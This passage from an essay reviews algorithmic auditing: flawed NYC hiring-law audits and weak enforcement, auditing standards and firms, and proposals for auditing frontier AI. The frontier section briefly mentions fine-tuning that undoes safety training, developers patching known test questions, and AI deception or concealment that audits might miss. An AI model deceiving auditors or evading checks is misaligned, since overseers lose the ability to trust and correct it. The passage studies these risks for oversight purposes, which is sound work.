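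An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits included a ratio above 1, because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. Although the law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, 86% of audits omitted it.

Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools "passed" verdicts, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These would be better examples of audit washing, the use of an audit to look accountable, than the survey's example, HireVue's press release.

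### What auditors think of the law

Many auditors share these criticisms. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The team included Briana Vecchione, one of the survey's five authors.

Auditors reported struggling to get data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but most employers rent their software from vendors, who control the models. The city put the duty on employers because it can regulate those within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. As a result, auditors depend on vendors that have no obligation under the law.

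Interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues distinguish four roles that auditors play, each with different services, and the law does little to specify which it requires. They blame industry lobbying for a definition of covered tools so narrow that most companies considered themselves exempt. Helping clients decide whether they needed an audit became part of an auditor's job. Auditors have some interest in either answer, because a yes brings them work and a no may please the client.

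In nine of the interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address anyway because clients cared about it. The rule therefore works as a pass mark, although the city did not set one. This may push vendors to keep their ratios above 0.8, which could be an improvement, but it also rewards choosing whatever data produces an acceptable number, a practice that worried some auditors.

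The sample is small, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. Auditors also stand to gain from a stricter law, which would bring them more clients. But their complaints about data match what *Auditing the Audits* found in the documents.

### The city's enforcement

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach". The agency had not received many complaints.

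The New York State Comptroller found one likely reason. In a December 2025 report on the law's first two years, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. State auditors had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Because most complaints get lost, the low number received is poor evidence that violations are rare.

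The Comptroller also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Nobody has adjudicated these. All 32 companies had posted an audit, because they came from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review could therefore find an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is a more serious violation and harder to detect.

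The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking and more use of the city's technology office, whose experts it had largely ignored. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, one of the most common auditors under the law, expect more consistent enforcement if the city keeps its promises. The refusals matter more than the promises, because waiting for complaints cannot solve null compliance.

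Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in 2026, with a larger budget and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to prepare by making an inventory of their hiring tools.

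The law has been slower to change. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office inside the department with its own complaints portal, but it was still in committee in June. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirement unchanged. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned employers in August not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, but did not report any fines by the city.

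### A first step towards what?

The law can reasonably be defended as a first step. Before it, almost nobody outside these companies could see how their hiring tools treated different groups. *Auditing the Audits* was possible only because employers had to publish something. The law also created paid work for auditors and let them try out methods, and other legislators can now see which flaws to fix. Gerchick's team recommends a central register, a standard format and permanent copies of old audits, all of which would be cheap.

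Illinois and Connecticut have departed from New York City's approach. Illinois regulates outcomes directly and has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut drew on New York City's law for an act that takes effect in October 2027, but chose notices to applicants over mandatory audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when someone sues, so an audit could still be worth paying for.

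New York's experience supports the survey's view that measurement is only one part of an audit. Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate the ratios but not what results are acceptable, so it is doubtful that the required calculations count as an audit under the survey's definition. The law also leaves communication and advocacy, the survey's last stage, to a page on the employer's website. It relies on job seekers to find the page, understand the ratios and apply elsewhere, which is difficult for someone who needs a job.

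Some employers may have quietly replaced a tool after seeing its results. No study has followed tools closely enough to know, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. Local Law 144 requires audits but doesn't require employers to act on the results. When the Comptroller audited the city, the department at least had to say which recommendations it would accept. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 doesn't have to respond to anyone about it under the law, as long as it publishes the number.

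## How auditors and governance researchers responded, and the auditing of frontier AI

SaTML gave the survey one of its two Distinguished Paper Awards in 2024, according to Brown University's computer science department, where co-author Victor Ojewale was a doctoral student. Ojewale told the department that audits by ProPublica and The Markup were "particularly good", largely because their methodology was so comprehensive. The authors chose those two newsrooms by hand, which is limited support for such a strong verdict. The award shows that computer scientists valued the survey, but later research better shows how people have used it.

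### What later research took from the survey

Andrew Kun's chapter *Can AI be Accountable?* relies directly on the survey. In Kun's account, accountability requires a "forum", such as a regulator or a group of citizens, that can question those responsible for a system, discuss their answers and impose a sanction. Kun takes from the survey that auditors need to explain why they are assessing a system, what they hope to achieve and how they will measure it. This is a fair reading, but Kun also writes that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes, which the survey found only for some fields.

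Kun's example of accountability done well is the pymetrics audit, which pymetrics paid for. The auditors had agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problems before publishing the results, and it passed. Kun treats the announcement of the results as the sanction and allows sanctions to be positive, so announcing a pass can count as one. But the case can't show what would have happened if pymetrics had failed.

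*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* applies the survey's definition of an audit to software that US crime laboratories use on DNA evidence. The software compares how well two explanations fit a sample, such as that it came from the suspect and two strangers or from three strangers. Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it must test which kinds of sample the software handles acceptably. Judges in two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had tested.

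A 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests. Angela Jin and colleagues compared it with five published laboratory reports and judged that all five could pass as compliant, yet fell short of what the standard's developers wanted. The developers intended laboratories to restrict their use of the software wherever it had failed in testing. In their reports, the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording, because a laboratory that only has to "address" or "consider" something can comply with little or no testing.

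Five reports are a small sample, and a weak report doesn't prove that the software got any particular case wrong. But judges may find compliance reassuring, and in *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence. The study also shows a gap in the survey's definition. The laboratories arguably count as independent because they did not build the software, but they were testing a tool they wanted to use.

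Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, cite the survey as showing that auditors look only at models. This overstates the finding, because the survey also found audits of datasets and wider institutions. They argue on safety grounds that auditors should examine how a company develops a model, partly because someone can tamper with the training data without leaving a visible trace in the finished product. They also think any fixed standard will soon be out of date, so they propose a permanent board to keep revising audit standards, like those in other safety-critical industries.

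The DNA study suggests that a board may not be enough. ASB 018 came from a standards board with rules on openness, balance and consensus, but its requirements were still vague.

### Two auditing firms on their own trade

The survey covered two consultancies, BABL AI and Eticas, mainly through their websites. Both have since published papers on auditing that describe problems that would not appear on a website, though neither consultancy set out to answer the survey.

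In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), BABL AI's Lam, Davidovic and colleagues propose a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing. The auditor turns a law or standard into a public list of criteria, each precise enough for the evidence to settle whether the system meets it. A system complies only if it meets all of them. The researchers also want auditors to be accredited and the results to be at least partly published. Their proposal draws on BABL AI's own audits under New York's Local Law 144.

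In the version they develop, the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that this is more efficient, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. They concede that testing by the auditor may better guard against rubber-stamping. The HireVue audit illustrates that risk, since ORCAA accepted the company's word on all 20 remedial steps.

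Lam and colleagues define auditing very differently from the survey. They exclude journalists and campaigners who probe a system without formal access, a group that includes the auditors the survey ranks highest for impact. They also count an auditor paid by the company as independent, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. These choices make sense if an audit is meant to reassure outsiders that a system follows a rule, but less sense if the rule is the problem. For example, an auditor can certify compliance with Local Law 144 no matter how large the gap between groups is.

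Eticas is more worried about unpublished audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Eticas completed two audits of national systems in the region, and neither audit was made public.

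One of these covered a child-welfare model that used data on 3.9 million children and produced monthly lists of priority cases for local offices. Its developers had trained it to predict whether the authorities would separate a child from their family, because it could predict that outcome best. It was therefore poor at finding mistreated children the authorities didn't know about. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of the training data.

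The model's main accuracy figure was also misleading. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it ranked children by risk, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, it flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, and the model flagged roughly the 5% it ranked highest. Out of 100,000 children, it would therefore flag about 5,000, of whom 219 would be separated and nearly 4,800 would stay with their families. It would miss 81 of the 300 children whom the authorities separated.

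Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 and doesn't know whether anyone acted on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that publication does more than regulation to turn audits into accountability. New York's experience suggests that publication isn't enough, and their survey of the region includes a case where a court mattered more. Two civil society groups challenged a face recognition system in Buenos Aires that was supposed to search only for fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional.

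Their main recommendation is for development banks and philanthropic funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Eticas would probably gain work from this, but it is a sensible way to create pressure where no regulator does. It would also produce audits that don't fit the survey's categories well. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Because the client was a bank, it is unclear whether Eticas would count as an internal or external auditor in the survey.

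### How much an auditor needs to see

With frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the behaviour that worries auditors most may never appear in ordinary use. This makes access more important. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors send inputs to a model and study its outputs.
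- **White-box access** lets them inspect and alter the model itself, including its weights, the numerical values that it learned in training.
- **Outside-the-box access** gives them documents and development records, such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

There are intermediate "grey-box" arrangements as well.

Auditors doing black-box testing can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. They also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its worst answers. If the developer knows the test questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

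White-box access helps with these problems because auditors can search the model's internals for weaknesses, or train it a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its safety training has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. Development records help auditors trace a fault to its source and choose better tests. A company could reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors run their analyses on its computers without copying the weights.

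Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more value in black-box access and argue that every auditor should have at least that. Black-box access exposes no trade secrets, and auditors can repeat the same test on different companies' models or after a model changes. They compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, and decides in advance how much contrary evidence would overturn it. The evidence needed for this test then determines how much further access to grant.

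The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and often need supplementing. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. *Gender Shades* partly supports them. It needed only the products' outputs, because the harm was visible there. But someone checking whether a company has trained an undisclosed model would learn very little from the outputs of its public one.

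### A proposal to audit whole companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published the most detailed plan for auditing frontier AI, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. They want outside auditors to use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. Among the earlier auditing frameworks they build on, they list BABL AI's paper and *Who Audits the Auditors?*, but not the survey. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already evaluate frontier models, so they have an interest in the market they propose.

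They would audit the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve a public chatbot and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might also relax a filter after the audit ends. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the public product's safeguards.

The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs are the authors' own loose estimates:

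| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, internal documents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
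| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what a company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 and considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, so current practice is at AAL-1.

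They also want review to continue after the first report. Auditors would examine slow-changing things like management and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a major release or incident. Software would monitor things that change faster. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse if these changed significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant.

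The plan is strictest on independence. Lead auditors could hold no shares in the company, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit. Auditing firms would avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other industries usually treat getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as a warning sign, and auditors may find it hard to stay below that level when there are so few frontier developers.

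Even with these rules, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay the auditor instead. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues say there is too little evidence to choose between these options, but at AAL-3 they would no longer let the audited company pay.

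The proposal agrees with many of the survey's lessons:

| | Survey | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Impact depends on the auditor's relationship with the target and with affected people | Audits mainly inform users, investors, insurers and policymakers |
| Beyond measurement | Put more work into finding harms and pressing for change | Recommend fixes, and give the board a full report and the public a summary |
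| Methods | Use a wider variety | Combine tests, documents, interviews and monitoring |
| Kinds of auditor | Combine the strengths of different fields | A lead auditor brings in specialists |
| Breadth | Look at the people and institutions around a model | Look at all of a company's systems, hardware and management |
| Precision | Be specific about the target, the goal and the demand | State the scope, criteria and level of assurance |
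| Timing and auditor type | Less important than goals, scope and communication | Both are central |
| Limits | Some harms are out of reach of any audit | Leaves out broad social effects such as economic change |

The disagreement over timing and auditor type comes from different ideas of success. The survey judges an audit by whether something changes afterwards, while Brundage and colleagues judge it by whether sceptical outsiders have good reason to believe its conclusions. An audit can meet the second standard without meeting the first. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is careless, and the company might carry on as before unless customers, insurers or regulators responded. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, had no confidential access, yet the companies it named improved their products.

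Brundage and colleagues cite the follow-up to *Gender Shades* as evidence that developers fix problems that outsiders find. The follow-up used no confidential information, so it was not a frontier AI audit by their definition. It supports their case for outside scrutiny more strongly than their case for deep access.

Still, they have a good reason to put more weight on access and independence than the survey does. Other researchers could repeat the *Gender Shades* test, but the public can't check an auditor's report that a company's unreleased model is safe. The report's credibility depends on what the auditor saw and who paid for the audit.

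### Who hires the auditors

As of January 2026, developers submitted to outside evaluations voluntarily and had considerable power over the terms, according to Brundage and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some pressure on developers to be evaluated. Companies that sign it must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, and those that comply are presumed to conform with the EU's AI Act. But signing is also voluntary, and Meta and Chinese AI companies were among those that had not signed.

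The firms that developers hire to audit their systems are outside auditors in the ordinary sense, and Cen and Alur would call them external. The survey classifies them as internal because they have contracts with the companies they examine. Those contracts are usually confidential, so readers of an audit often can't tell what the company let the auditors inspect or publish.
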